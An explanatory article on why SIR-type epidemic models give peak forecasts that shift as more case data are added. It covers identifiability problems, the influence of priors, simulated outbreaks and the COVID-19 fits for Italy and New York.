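# Why epidemic peak forecasts from SIR-type models change with the length of the fitting window

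## How does an SIR model turn past case counts into a predicted peak?

Epidemiologists often predict the peak of an outbreak by fitting a compartmental model to the cases reported so far and then running the model forward. A compartmental model divides a population into groups and sets the rates at which people move between them. The best-known is the susceptible-infectious-removed (SIR) model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. Its peak predictions are often unstable, and refitting the model with a few more weeks of data can greatly change the peak's predicted size and date.

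Susanto, Tjahjono and colleagues (2020), in *How many can you infect?*, fitted an SIR model to counts of active cases, recoveries and deaths from Italy's first COVID-19 wave, once with data up to 23 March 2020 and again with data up to 26 April. The shorter fit put the peak at the end of March, about three weeks before the real one on 19 April. The extra 34 days of data more than doubled the fitted pool of susceptible people, from about 77,000 to about 161,000. Running the equations with each set of fitted values gives a peak of just under 50,000 active cases for the shorter fit and more than 100,000 for the longer one. The longer fit was also poor, because no single pair of constant rates could match the weeks both before and after the national lockdown took effect. *SUIHTER* (2021) applied a more elaborate model, with added compartments for isolated and hospitalised people, to Italy's second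 wave, and reports that the model could not predict the peak correctly from data that stopped more than 30 days before the peak.

### The equations and the peak condition

Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, a study of England's Omicron wave of COVID-19, write the model in shares of the population, which removes the need to know the population's total size:

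$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

Here S, I and R are the shares of people who are susceptible, infectious and removed, where "removed" covers both the dead and those who have recovered with immunity. The term βSI is the rate of new infections. In a fully susceptible population, each infectious person would infect others at the transmission rate β. When only a share S of the population can still catch the disease, that rate drops to βS, and multiplying by I gives the total for everyone infectious. The term is negative in the first equation and positive in the second because each newly infected person moves from the susceptible group to the infectious group. The term γI is the rate at which people stop being infectious. The inverse of the removal rate γ is the infectious period ρ = 1/γ, the average time a person stays infectious.

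When everyone is susceptible, one case infects an average of β people a day for 1/γ days, or β/γ people in total. This total is the basic reproduction number, R0 (unrelated to R, the removed group). In many outbreaks, vaccination or earlier infection protects part of the population, so the model also needs the initial susceptible fraction, S0. In the first weeks, S stays close to S0 and infections rise exponentially at the early growth rate r = βS0 − γ.

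The peak follows from the second equation, which factors into

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\gamma\,(R_0S-1)\,I$$

While R0 times S exceeds 1, each case causes more than one new case on average, and the infectious share grows. It peaks when S falls to 1/R0, then shrinks. If β and γ are constant, this peak can occur only because too few susceptible people remain to sustain growth. As Susanto and colleagues observed, anyone who fits a constant-rate SIR model to a slowing outbreak therefore implicitly attributes the slowdown to herd immunity.

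Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) chose β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 per day to resemble New York City before its March 2020 lockdown. With these values, the infectious period is about 14 days and R0 is 3. In a population of ten million that starts with one infectious person, about 1% have caught the infection by day 80. The infectious share peaks around day 120, when a third of the population is still susceptible.

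### Prevalence, incidence and final size

"The peak" can refer to either prevalence or incidence. Prevalence is the number of people infectious at one time (I in the equations), and incidence is the number newly infected per day or week (βSI). For each, the peak size is the highest value it reaches, and the peak timing is the date it reaches that value. Incidence peaks first. With Melikechi and colleagues' values, it peaks at roughly 290,000 new infections a day, when 57% of the population is still susceptible. Prevalence keeps rising for about nine more days, to around three million infectious people.

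The outbreak is far from over at either date. In this example, about 67% of the population has been infected by the peak of prevalence, and about 94% by the end of the outbreak, which is its final size. A forecaster can therefore get the final size roughly right and the peak badly wrong, or the reverse.

Most surveillance systems count new cases (incidence), while prevalence usually goes unobserved. In *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications*, Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2024) re-examined an influenza model whose developers had treated incidence data as prevalence. This did fairly little harm to the forecasts, but it biased the estimates of β and γ, which could no longer be properly interpreted as rates of infection and recovery.

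Surveillance also misses many infections. The observed fraction, μ, is the share of infections that appear in the data, whether as reported cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Those events come days or weeks after infection, so a peak in admissions trails the peak in infections that caused it. Susanto and colleagues' Italian fit had no separate μ, which helps explain why its susceptible pool was only 161,000 people in a country of about 60 million. The fit sets the pool size so that the curve bends where the reported cases bent. The figure therefore absorbs unreported infections and the effect of the lockdown, and is not an estimate of how many Italians could catch the virus.

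Many forecasters use the SEIR model, which adds a group of exposed people (E) who are infected but not yet infectious. This builds in a delay between catching the disease and passing it on. The term "SIR-type" covers SEIR and the other extensions of the SIR model.

### Fitting the model

Turning case counts into a predicted peak takes six steps.

1. Choose a fitting window, which runs from a start date to a cut-off date, the last day of data that the fit may use.
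2. Fix any parameters that other studies have already measured, and guess starting values for the rest.
3. Simulate the outbreak over the window and convert the simulated infections into expected reports, using μ and any reporting delay.
4. Compare the expected reports with the real ones and score the mismatch.
5. Adjust the parameters and simulate again, until no further change improves the score.
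6. Run the model on past the cut-off date with the parameters that scored best, and read the peak off the curve.

Scoring uses only the case counts inside the fitting window. If the cut-off date falls before the peak, the peak appears only in step 6, on a part of the curve that was not compared with any observations.

Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, used a routine of this kind on weekly deaths from London's first COVID-19 wave. Their model had 16 age groups and many parameters, but they took nearly all the parameter values from the literature, including a 3.7-day latent period and a 2.5-day infectious period. They estimated only R0, which they restricted to between 1.3 and 3, and the delay between a death and its official notification. Each week they added the new data, refitted the model and forecast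 the next one to four weeks.

Fitting methods differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch between model and data. Least squares adds up the squared differences and looks for the parameters that make the sum smallest. Susanto and colleagues used least squares on the Italian counts, varying β, γ and the starting number of susceptible people.

Maximum likelihood begins with a statistical description of the noise and picks the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. If daily hospital admissions H vary around the model's expected value h according to a Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts, then the quantity to maximise is

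$$\sum_t \left(H_t\log h_t-h_t\right)$$

plus a constant that does not depend on the parameters. When the noise is normal with the same variance every day, the method gives the same parameters as least squares.

Bayesian fitting adds a prior, a probability distribution for the parameters that expresses what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives, up to a constant, the posterior, a distribution over the parameter sets that remain plausible. Keeling and Dyson fitted their SIR model this way, then ran it forward many times with parameters drawn from the posterior to get a distribution of possible peaks.

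Least squares alone gives a single curve. *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models* (Mohammed, Karami and Chowell, 2025) describes the usual way to put a range around it, the parametric bootstrap. The forecaster generates a few hundred artificial data sets by adding random noise to the fitted curve, refits the model to each one and runs every refitted model forward. The middle 95% of the resulting trajectories serves as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future observation with 95% probability. The interval may not achieve that probability, because the artificial data all come from the fitted model and so account for noise in the counts but not for errors in the model itself.

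All of these methods will produce an answer from almost any data, even when the data are too noisy or limited to distinguish one set of parameter values from another. Statisticians use the term practical identifiability for whether such data can make that distinction.

### Expanding and rolling windows

As an outbreak goes on, a forecaster has to decide whether to keep using the oldest data. An expanding window keeps its start date and grows as reports arrive. A rolling window has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest day each time a new one is added. A rolling window of w days that ends on day k contains the observations from day k − w + 1 to day k. *A Novel Framework for Modeling Quarantinable Disease Transmission* (2025) sets w at 30 days and uses each window to predict the next day.

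*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) used both an expanding and a rolling window on three American COVID-19 waves. The expanding window grew from 30 to 80 days in 10-day steps, and the rolling window covered 10 days at a time.

The labels for fitting windows in the literature are not reliable. Rama and colleagues call their scheme a rolling window, but by default it uses all past data, which makes it an expanding one. They did weight recent weeks more heavily, so the latest week counts fully, the week before it half as much, the week before that a third as much, and so on.

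The start date can matter as much as the cut-off date. Susanto and colleagues also fitted the Italian data from 23 March to 26 April alone. That window ends on the same day as their longest one, but it gave a transmission rate of 0.119 per day, less than half the 0.246 from the full series.

### Forecasts and projections

A curve that runs past the cut-off date can be either a forecast or a projection. The *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* separates models that attempt to predict "what will happen", which produce forecasts, from models of "what would happen if" circumstances unfolded in a particular way, which produce projections. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that forecasts also rest on assumptions, for instance about behaviour or policy. But a forecaster has to include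 the uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast, while someone making a projection states the conditions and need not say how likely they are.

Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London drew a finer distinction at a workshop summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. He reserved "projection" for an extrapolation in which present conditions stay constant and used "scenario" for one in which they change in some assumed way.

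An SIR model run forward with constant fitted rates yields a projection of what would happen if people kept mixing as they did during the fitting window. A forecast must also account for the chance that mixing will change. If the government then closes schools and the peak reaches only a third of the predicted height, the curve has failed as a forecast, but it may still have been sound as a projection because its condition no longer held. Published curves are often not labelled as either, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they were wrong.

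### The Richards curve

Some forecasters skip the compartments and fit an S-shaped curve directly to cumulative cases. The most common choice is the Richards curve. Araujo, Codeço and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Epidemiological modeling*, write it as

$$J(t)=L-L\left[1+\alpha e^{b(t-t_j)}\right]^{-1/\alpha}$$

where J(t) is the number of cases up to week t, L is the total by the end of the epidemic, and t_j is the week in which the curve is steepest, which is the peak of new cases. The other two parameters set the shape, and they correspond to quantities in the SIR model: b is the early growth rate, and R0 = 1/(1 − α). An α of two-thirds, for example, matches an R0 of 3. The two curves are close relatives rather than the same curve, but the Richards curve is much quicker to fit because it spares the computer from solving differential equations. Araujo and colleagues needed the speed.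 They scanned 14 years of records from all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities and described 18,567 dengue epidemics.

Each of those fits used a full 52-week season, with the peak already in the data. Well before the peak, the formula is almost the same as exponential growth, $Le^{b(t-t_j)}$, and a larger epidemic with a later peak has the same early curve as a smaller one with an earlier peak.

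## Why do early data reveal the growth rate but not the peak?

In its first weeks, an SIR epidemic is as ambiguous as the Richards curve. While S stays close to S0, infections grow exponentially at the rate r = βS0 − γ, and in a population of N people the expected number of reported cases per day is

$$N\mu\beta S_0I(0)\,e^{rt}$$

where I(0) is the infectious share on day 0. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Its slope is r, and its height depends on the product μβS0I(0). A straight line has no other features, so the counts supply two numbers from which to estimate five unknowns (β, γ, S0, μ and I(0)). More precise counts would only sharpen the same two numbers.

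### The size of the peak

Keeling and Dyson worked out how the peak depends on these unknowns. In the SIR model, the infectious share at the peak of prevalence is

$$I_{\text{peak}}=\frac{S_0}{r\rho+1}\left[r\rho-\ln(r\rho+1)\right]$$

The formula follows from the SIR equations. Dividing the equation for S by the equation for R gives dS/dR = −R0S, so S = S0 exp(−R0R), where R counts removals since the outbreak began. At the peak, S = 1/R0, so R = ln(R0S0)/R0. Everyone from the original pool who is neither susceptible nor removed must be infectious, so I = S0 − S − R. The last step uses the definition of r to replace R0 with (rρ + 1)/S0.

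The table applies the formula to three epidemics that all initially grow at 0.2 per day, so cases double every three and a half days. The last column comes from a companion equation for peak incidence, which must be solved numerically.

| Infectious period (ρ) | S0 | R0 | Peak prevalence | Peak incidence per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 4.8 | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 days | 50% | 3.2 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
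| 7 days | 10% | 24 | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With suitable starting values, the three epidemics produce the same early case counts, but their peak prevalence differs by a factor of five. A forecaster might rule out the third row because its R0 of 24 is higher than the usual estimates for measles. That would require knowledge of other diseases, since the early case counts fit the third row as well as the first.

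The growth rate r and the infectious period ρ together give the product R0S0 = rρ + 1, not R0 itself. *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (2018) warns that neglecting prior immunity can lead to a dramatic underestimate of R0. In the third row, assuming that everyone was susceptible would give an R0 of 2.4, a tenth of the true value.

Peak prevalence and peak incidence are both proportional to S0, but the infectious period affects prevalence much more than incidence. Lengthening it from three days to seven multiplies peak prevalence by 2.7 and peak incidence by only 1.3, because a longer period mostly keeps the same people infectious for longer. An error in S0 therefore affects forecasts of daily cases or hospital admissions more than a moderate error in the infectious period does.

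### Unreported infections

The observed fraction μ adds a further ambiguity, which lasts for the whole outbreak. Suppose that s and i are the susceptible and infectious shares measured as fractions of S0, so that s = S/S0 and i = I/S0. The model becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-(\beta S_0)\,s\,i,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=(\beta S_0)\,s\,i-\gamma i$$

and the daily reports are N(μS0)(βS0)si. In these equations μ appears only in the product μS0, and any change in S0 can be offset by a change in β. An epidemic with a fifth of the susceptible pool, five times the transmission rate and five times the observed fraction therefore produces identical reports from the first day to the last, provided that it also starts with a fifth as many infectious people. The first row of the table with μ at 10% and the third row with μ at 50% are such a pair. Surveillance could not tell them apart, although 10.9% of the population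 is infectious at the peak of one and 2.2% at the peak of the other.

Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) proved in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that the SEIR model has the same property when the reporting rate is unknown. Keeling and Dyson encountered it when they fitted simulated hospital admissions. Even with late data, they could determine only the product of μ and S0.

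This matters less to a hospital planner, because peak admissions depend on that same product. But the product cannot be estimated from the exponential phase alone either, because the height of the line also depends on I(0). Estimating the number of infections requires separating μ from S0, and a wrong value of μ can lead to large errors. Jahedi and Yorke (2020), in *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, give the example of New York City, which by May 2020 had over 185,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases and an estimated 20,200 deaths. If nearly all infections had been confirmed, an epidemic that infected half the city's 8.4 million residents would have killed about 462,000 people. Antibody surveys implied that fewer than 9% of infections had been confirmed, which lowers the figure to about 40,000.

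*A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) assumes that the whole population is susceptible at the start, which is reasonable for a new virus. Under that assumption, the transmission rate and the reporting fraction cannot be estimated separately while nearly everyone is still susceptible, but data from later in the outbreak can determine both.

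### The slowing of growth

A constant-rate SIR model can locate the peak only after S has fallen enough to bend the straight line. The bend is slight at first. For the epidemic in the table's first row, the growth rate drops from 0.200 to 0.197 per day by the time 1% of the initially susceptible people have been infected, and to 0.183 by the time 5% have.

The logistic curve, a simpler relative of the SIR model, shows how much the forecast depends on this bend. If C is the cumulative number of cases and K the final total, the curve satisfies

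$$\frac{dC}{dt}=rC\left(1-\frac{C}{K}\right)$$

Dividing by C gives the current growth rate of cumulative cases, g = r(1 − C/K). Solving for K gives

$$K=\frac{C}{1-g/r}$$

Suppose an outbreak's early growth rate r was 0.20 per day. If the current growth rate g is 0.195, the final total K will be 40 times the cases so far, C. If g is 0.19, it will be 20 times, and if g is 0.18, 10 times. A difference of 0.015 per day in the current growth rate therefore changes the final total by a factor of four. New cases peak at a height of rK/4, when C reaches K/2, so the predicted peak height changes by the same factor.

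Real case counts are rarely accurate enough to measure growth that precisely. The growth rate g is roughly today's new cases divided by the total so far, so a 5% error in today's count causes a 5% error in g. Suppose the true g is 0.19, for which the formula gives 20 times C. The formula gives 10 times C if today's count is 5% too low and 400 times C if it is 5% too high. At 6% too high, g exceeds r and there is no finite answer. Fitting over many days averages out some of this noise, but the fit also has to estimate r, and taking r as 0.205 instead of 0.20 cuts the multiple from 20 to 14. Changes in reporting can also alter the measured growth rate by this much even when transmission has not slowed.

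In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) fitted a slightly more flexible version of the logistic curve to simulated outbreaks with a true final total, K, of 20,000. Data from before the peak were enough to estimate the early growth rate precisely. For K, the upper end of the 95% interval was typically at least ten times the lower end until the data came close to the peak or passed it. In the noisier simulations, the interval for K could widen as growth began to slow, and it narrowed sharply once the data included the decline. They also caution that the limits a fitting program places on a parameter can make its interval look narrower than the data justify, which may help to explain why the intervals were narrower earlier.

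### The date of the peak

The date is much less sensitive than the size to an error in the susceptible pool. On the logistic curve, the ratio C/(K − C) grows by a factor of e^(rt) and reaches 1 at the peak of new cases, so the time left until the peak is

$$\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{K}{C}-1\right)$$

If r is 0.20, the peak is 11, 15 or 18 days away when the final total is 10, 20 or 40 times C. Each doubling of the final total delays the peak by about three and a half days, which is one doubling time of the early epidemic. In the SIR model, an epidemic with twice as many susceptible people and the same number of infectious people also needs one more doubling to reach the same stage.

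The growth rate affects the timing of the peak far more than the final total does. Halving r doubles the wait, so with a final total of 20 times C, the peak is 15 days away if r is 0.20 and 29 days away if r is 0.10. Early data measure r better than any other quantity, so if the constant-rate model is right, a forecaster can have a usable date for the peak and still be wrong about its height by a factor of four.

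### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data, without noise or gaps, would fit only one value of it. When neither μ nor S0 is known from other sources, neither is structurally identifiable, so more case counts cannot separate them. Practical identifiability is a stricter standard because it depends on real data, which are noisy and limited.

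The rates β and γ can usually be recovered from perfect data but not from real, noisy data. Melikechi and colleagues point out that when the starting conditions are known, perfect counts determine both rates even if the counts end before the peak. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025) reports that new case counts similarly identify every parameter of an SEIR model when the starting conditions are known. Less can be recovered if surveillance detects an unknown share k of the people currently infectious. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) reduces the SIR model to a single equation for the observed curve, in which β and k appear only as the ratio β/k, so even perfect data would give γ and that ratio but not β.

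The SEIR model has another ambiguity, even when surveillance counts every infectious person. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen showed that swapping the rate of leaving the exposed group with the rate of leaving the infectious group, and adjusting the starting conditions, gives exactly the same prevalence curve. They simulated an outbreak with an average exposed period of 3.3 days and an infectious period of 10 days, then started a standard fitting program from a million different guesses. About 80% of the guesses led to the swapped answer, with 10 days exposed and 3.3 days infectious. In this example the swapped answer has an S0 of 2.1, more than twice the whole population, so an upper limit on S0 would exclude it. Forecasters can't use that check when the reported share is unknown. Both answers still give the same effective reproduction number (R0 multiplied by the current susceptible share),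 which also does not depend on the reporting rate.

Practical identifiability is harder to define because it depends on the amount of noise and on how much error the forecaster can accept. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (Wang and Hao, 2025) defines it formally using the Fisher information matrix, which summarises how much the fitted curve moves at the observation times when the parameters change. Wang and Hao prove that the data identify all the parameters if and only if this matrix is invertible. If it is not, the parameters can change in at least one direction with almost no effect on the fit. Computed matrices are rarely exactly singular, so the analyst has to choose a threshold below which the effect is treated as zero. When Wang and Hao applied the method to an SEIR model of the 2004–05 influenza season in the United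 States, the predictions were most uncertain in the initial stages and at the peak.

### A thousand fits to one epidemic

Melikechi and colleagues found which combinations of β and γ fit the data almost equally well in the SIR model. They added random noise to the daily infections from an epidemic with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 in a city of ten million, then estimated β and γ by maximum likelihood. They repeated this 1,000 times with new noise. The data ran to about the peak, by which time more than half the population had been infected, and the fits used the correct starting conditions and the correct fraction of infections observed.

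The 1,000 pairs of estimates lay close to a line of slope 1. A fit that overestimated β overestimated γ by almost the same amount, so β − γ stayed close to its true value of 0.14. This difference is the early growth rate, when nearly everyone is susceptible. The ratio β/γ, which is R0, varied widely, from 1.88 to 5.01 around a true value of 3. If β − γ is 0.14, that range corresponds to infectious periods between 6 and 29 days.

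Keeling and Dyson's formula gives a peak prevalence of 13% of the population at the low end of that range and 48% at the high end, compared with a true value of 30%. Peak incidence varies much less, from 2.3% to 3.2% of the population per day, around a true value of 2.9%. The uncertainty about new cases is therefore smaller than the spread in R0 suggests, at least when the forecaster already knows S0 and μ.

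The noise in this test also had a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day throughout, while the true number of new infections on day 80 was only about 14,000. So most of the usable information came from the last few weeks before the peak.

Melikechi and colleagues then explained the pattern mathematically. They considered all the ways of changing β and γ by a fixed distance ε and asked which change would alter the epidemic least. The answer is a move along the line of slope 1, and the gap it opens up between the two epidemics is approximately

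$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt2\,r}\left(e^{rt}-1\right)I(0)$$

as a share of the population. Every other change of the same size produces a larger gap. The approximation replaces S with 1, so it fails once many people have been infected. In numerical checks with R0 between 1.5 and 12 and populations from ten thousand to ten million, it held until about 80% of the time to the peak.

For the city of ten million, setting ε = 0.03 raises β and γ by 0.021 each and lowers R0 from 3 to 2.5. The two epidemics differ by about 670 infections out of 6,700 after 60 days, halfway to the peak, and by about 11,000 out of 110,000 after 80 days. The gap grows exponentially but stays at 10% of the total, so it looks the same as a 10% error in the number of people infected at the start or in the observed fraction. Melikechi and colleagues could use the gap in their fits because they assumed both quantities were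 known, but it gives almost no help to a forecaster who has to estimate them too.

The paper also calculates how often a statistical test would miss a real difference. With 60 days of data, complete reporting and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the best possible test has an even chance of missing a change of ε = 0.064. Along the line of slope 1, a change of that size moves R0 from 3 to about 2.2 or 6.7. The paper describes the noise in this calculation as 20% of new cases, but its formula uses 20% of the people currently infectious, which in this epidemic is about equal to the number of new infections each day. If the noise were 20% of new infections, the same formula would narrow the range to between 2.8 and 3.3. Both ranges assume that the starting conditions and the observed fraction are known exactly.

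Both calculations treat each day's error as independent of the next. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) argues that independent errors miss important features of real epidemic data, including strong day-to-day dependence and random variation in the timing and size of the peak. Errors that persist for several days average out more slowly than independent ones, so the same number of real observations probably contains less information.

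### Fits to real outbreaks in New York

Melikechi and colleagues fitted their model to New York City's reported COVID-19 cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, just before the lockdown. The data could not determine the observed fraction, so they repeated the fit with assumed values from 1% to 25%. The infectious periods and growth rates in the table follow from their estimates of β and γ.

| Assumed observed fraction | β per day | γ per day | β − γ | Infectious period | R0 |
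|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.3 hours | 1.03 |
| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 5.7 hours | 1.14 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 15 hours | 1.39 |
| 20% | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 2.2 days | 2.35 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 4.2 days | 3.58 |

The growth rate barely changes from row to row, while R0 ranges from just above 1 to very high. The large values of γ imply an infectious period of an hour or a few hours, which is far too short for COVID-19, and Melikechi and colleagues say such values are probably unrealistic. The fitted growth rate of about 0.6 per day, at which cases double in little more than a day, is for reported cases. It was probably higher than the growth rate of infections because the city was expanding its testing during those two weeks.

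Even data from the whole wave may not determine the infectious period. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, fitted 84 days of New York's Omicron cases, from the start of the wave until it had nearly ended. One good fit had an infectious period of 2.9 days and an R0 of about 1.5. Another had an infectious period of 25.6 days and an R0 of about 5.5. The two curves nearly coincide, with errors of 6.4% and 5.9% and early growth rates of 0.174 and 0.175 per day. They separate slightly in the tail, where the second declines more slowly.

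In theory, the tail should be enough to choose between them, because Shayak and colleagues proved that the initial growth rate and the final decay rate together determine R0 and the infectious period. But when they read the two rates directly off the New York data, they got an infectious period of 10.1 days and an R0 of 3.5, which matches neither fit. The method also needs data from the end of the outbreak, so it cannot help predict the peak.

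Once the data include the peak, however, a forecaster can be wrong about the infectious period and still describe the case curve well. Both Omicron fits reproduce the observed peak and imply a final total of about a million reported cases, but they give different estimates of how many people were infectious at once and what share of the susceptible pool escaped infection.

### Four forecasts for New York

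Before a wave ends, different assumptions about susceptible people can produce very different forecasts from the same recent death counts. In the spring of 2020, after the lockdown had begun, the *New York Times* asked several groups to predict COVID-19 deaths in New York City. Four of them gave predictions for four weeks or more. Columbia University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Los Alamos National Laboratory expected deaths to fall gradually, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) expected a much steeper drop.

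The forecasts listed deaths but not how many people were still susceptible. Jahedi and Yorke tried to recover that number with a simple weekly model:

$$I_{n+1}=S_n\left(1-e^{-\beta_nI_n}\right),\qquad S_{n+1}=S_n-I_{n+1}$$

Here β_n is an infectious person's average number of contacts in week n that are close enough to pass on the virus. They treated each week's deaths as proportional to the number of infectious people. Any starting ratio of infectious to susceptible people then implies a series of contact rates that reproduces the forecast exactly. They chose the ratio that kept the contact rate nearly constant in the middle of the forecast period, since contacts should not change much during a lockdown.

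The initial ratios of infectious to susceptible people were 0.058 for Los Alamos, 0.062 for MIT, 0.136 for Columbia and 1.610 for IHME. If these two groups made up the whole population at the start, 88% to 94% of people were still susceptible in the first three forecasts, but only 38% were in IHME's. The model can reproduce the steep drop in IHME's forecast only if infectious people already outnumber susceptible ones. Deaths then fall because almost nobody is left to infect, even though the implied contact rate is much higher than in the other three forecasts.

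This reconstruction does not establish what any of the groups assumed. Jahedi and Yorke offer another explanation for the IHME forecast, in which the contact rate falls quickly to almost zero. In their 2026 paper with Shayak, they attribute the four forecasts more firmly to different values for the initial susceptible fraction. The original analysis supports the weaker conclusion that a nearly exhausted susceptible pool and a near-total halt in contacts can produce the same forecast of deaths.

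## How does the predicted peak change as data are added in simulated outbreaks?

When a forecast for a real outbreak misses the peak, the cause is hard to establish. People may have changed their behaviour, the model may have left out something important, or there may have been too little data. Simulation rules out the first two explanations. A researcher generates an outbreak from an SIR model with known, constant parameters, then fits the same model only to the data up to a cut-off date. The true peak is known and the model is correct, so any error must come from the noise, the short fitting window or the priors. Repeating the test with new noise also shows whether the errors are random or tend to go in one direction. Forecasters of real outbreaks face these problems and others, so these tests are close to a best case.

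### An outbreak that peaks on day 50

Keeling and Dyson simulated outbreaks in which infections and removals occurred at random. On average, one infected person in ten went to hospital, at the moment they stopped being infectious, and the fit used only the daily admissions. Keeling and Dyson shifted every outbreak in time so that admissions peaked on day 50. They then estimated all the parameters at once, starting from these priors:

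| Parameter | True value | Prior mean | Middle 95% of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (r) | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day | 0.02 to 0.56 |
| Infectious period (ρ) | 7 days | 7 days | 0.2 to 26 days |
| Initial susceptible fraction (S0) | 50% | 50% | 6% to 94% |
| Observed fraction (μ) | 10% | 41% | 2% to 92% |

The priors are vague, and Keeling and Dyson note that more informative ones would help in practice. Three of the four priors are centred on the true values, but the prior for μ has a mean four times too high.

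They fitted the model to the data up to days 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Solving the SIR equations with the true values gives the state of a typical outbreak on each of those days:

| Cut-off date | Initially susceptible people infected so far | Daily admissions per 100,000 | Growth rate of admissions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 0.6% | 2 | 0.198 |
| Day 30 | 4% | 17 | 0.186 |
| Day 40 | 22% | 84 | 0.123 |
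| Day 50 | 58% | 156 | 0 |
| Day 60 | 78% | 104 | −0.07 |

In a population of one million, the fits that stopped on day 20, 30 or 40 reliably recovered only the growth rate and could not predict later admissions, even though admissions had already passed half their peak level by day 40. The fits to day 50 and day 60 were far better. They slightly overestimated the infectious period, an error Keeling and Dyson attribute to the simulation's one-day time steps. They still recovered only the product of μ and S0, but that is enough to predict admissions.

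Keeling and Dyson then repeated the test on a hundred outbreaks for each of three population sizes. With 100,000 people, the predictions became accurate only close to the peak. They became accurate sooner with one million or ten million people, because random variation is smaller relative to the number of admissions. The early predictions for these larger populations were still substantially too high.

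The direction of the error changed as data were added. In the smallest population, fits to less than 15 days of data generally underestimated the peak. A typical outbreak in that population has produced only about four admissions by day 15, and a slow, irregular start often led the fits to underestimate the growth rate, r. If r is estimated as 0.1 instead of 0.2 and everything else is right, the predicted peak in admissions falls by more than half.

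Once admissions were growing exponentially, the fits estimated r well, and the median and mean predictions of the peak were generally too high. The 95% prediction intervals still usually contained the true peak, but they were very wide.

### How the prior shapes an early forecast

Keeling and Dyson suspected that the prior for μ was causing the overestimates. To check, they simulated a forecast in which only the growth rate was known, by fixing r at its true value of 0.2, drawing the other parameters from their priors and calculating the peak for each draw. The median peak was about 233% of the true one. Replacing the prior for μ with one whose mean was the correct 10% cut the median almost fivefold, to about 48%, without any change in the data.

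The new prior has the right mean, 10%, but gives a peak half the right size, partly because the prior is skewed. Its median is only about 7.5%, so most draws of μ are too low.

Errors in the infectious period, ρ, also lower the median predicted peak. In this simulation, peak admissions are proportional to peak prevalence divided by ρ. With r = 0.2 in the formula for peak prevalence, peak admissions are highest when ρ is about 6.6 days, close to the true value of 7. Overestimating or underestimating ρ therefore lowers the predicted peak. An infectious period of one day would cut it by about half, and one of 20 days by about a quarter.

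SIR forecasts therefore do not always overestimate the peak early on. With the second prior, fits to the exponential phase would probably have been too low. Either prior loses influence as growth slows, and the predicted peak moves towards the true one. The forecast would steadily fall or steadily rise with each weekly update, even though the outbreak followed the same constant-rate model throughout.

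### Equally good fits and noisier counts

The choice of model can affect the forecast much as a prior does. Hossain and Alam (2026), in *Fractional Order or False Memory*, studied an SIR model with one extra parameter, called the order, which lets the current rates of change depend on the outbreak's whole history. An order of 1 gives the ordinary SIR model. They simulated an outbreak with an order of 0.9 in a population of one million, in which new cases peaked at 29,070 on day 95.

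In one simulated run, fitting the first 60 days with the order fixed at 0.7, 0.9 and 1 gave three almost equally good fits, with growth rates between 0.119 and 0.124 per day. Their predicted peaks were 38,147, 25,517 and 21,806 cases a day, so the highest was 75% above the lowest. Even the prediction from the correct order, 0.9, was 12% too low.

Hossain and Alam then compared three forecasting methods on 60 new outbreaks. The first used the ordinary SIR model, and the second used whichever of nine orders between 0.6 and 1 fitted best. Both reported a single curve, with a prediction interval that allowed only for noise in the counts. The third method averaged over the nine orders, giving more weight to those that fitted better. Hossain and Alam tested all three with Poisson noise and with stronger noise, which typically moves a large daily count by about a third. The best-fitting order gave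 larger errors in peak size than the ordinary SIR model in every test, so the table omits it. For the other two methods, the table gives the average error in the predicted peak size and how often the 90% prediction interval contained the peak.

| Noise | Days of data | Error, ordinary SIR | Peak inside interval, ordinary SIR | Error, averaged | Peak inside interval, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
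| Poisson | 60 | 26% | 2% | 39% | 55% |
| Poisson | 80 | 6% | 2% | 6% | 95% |
| Stronger | 60 | 44% | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| Stronger | 80 | 27% | 50% | 42% | 68% |

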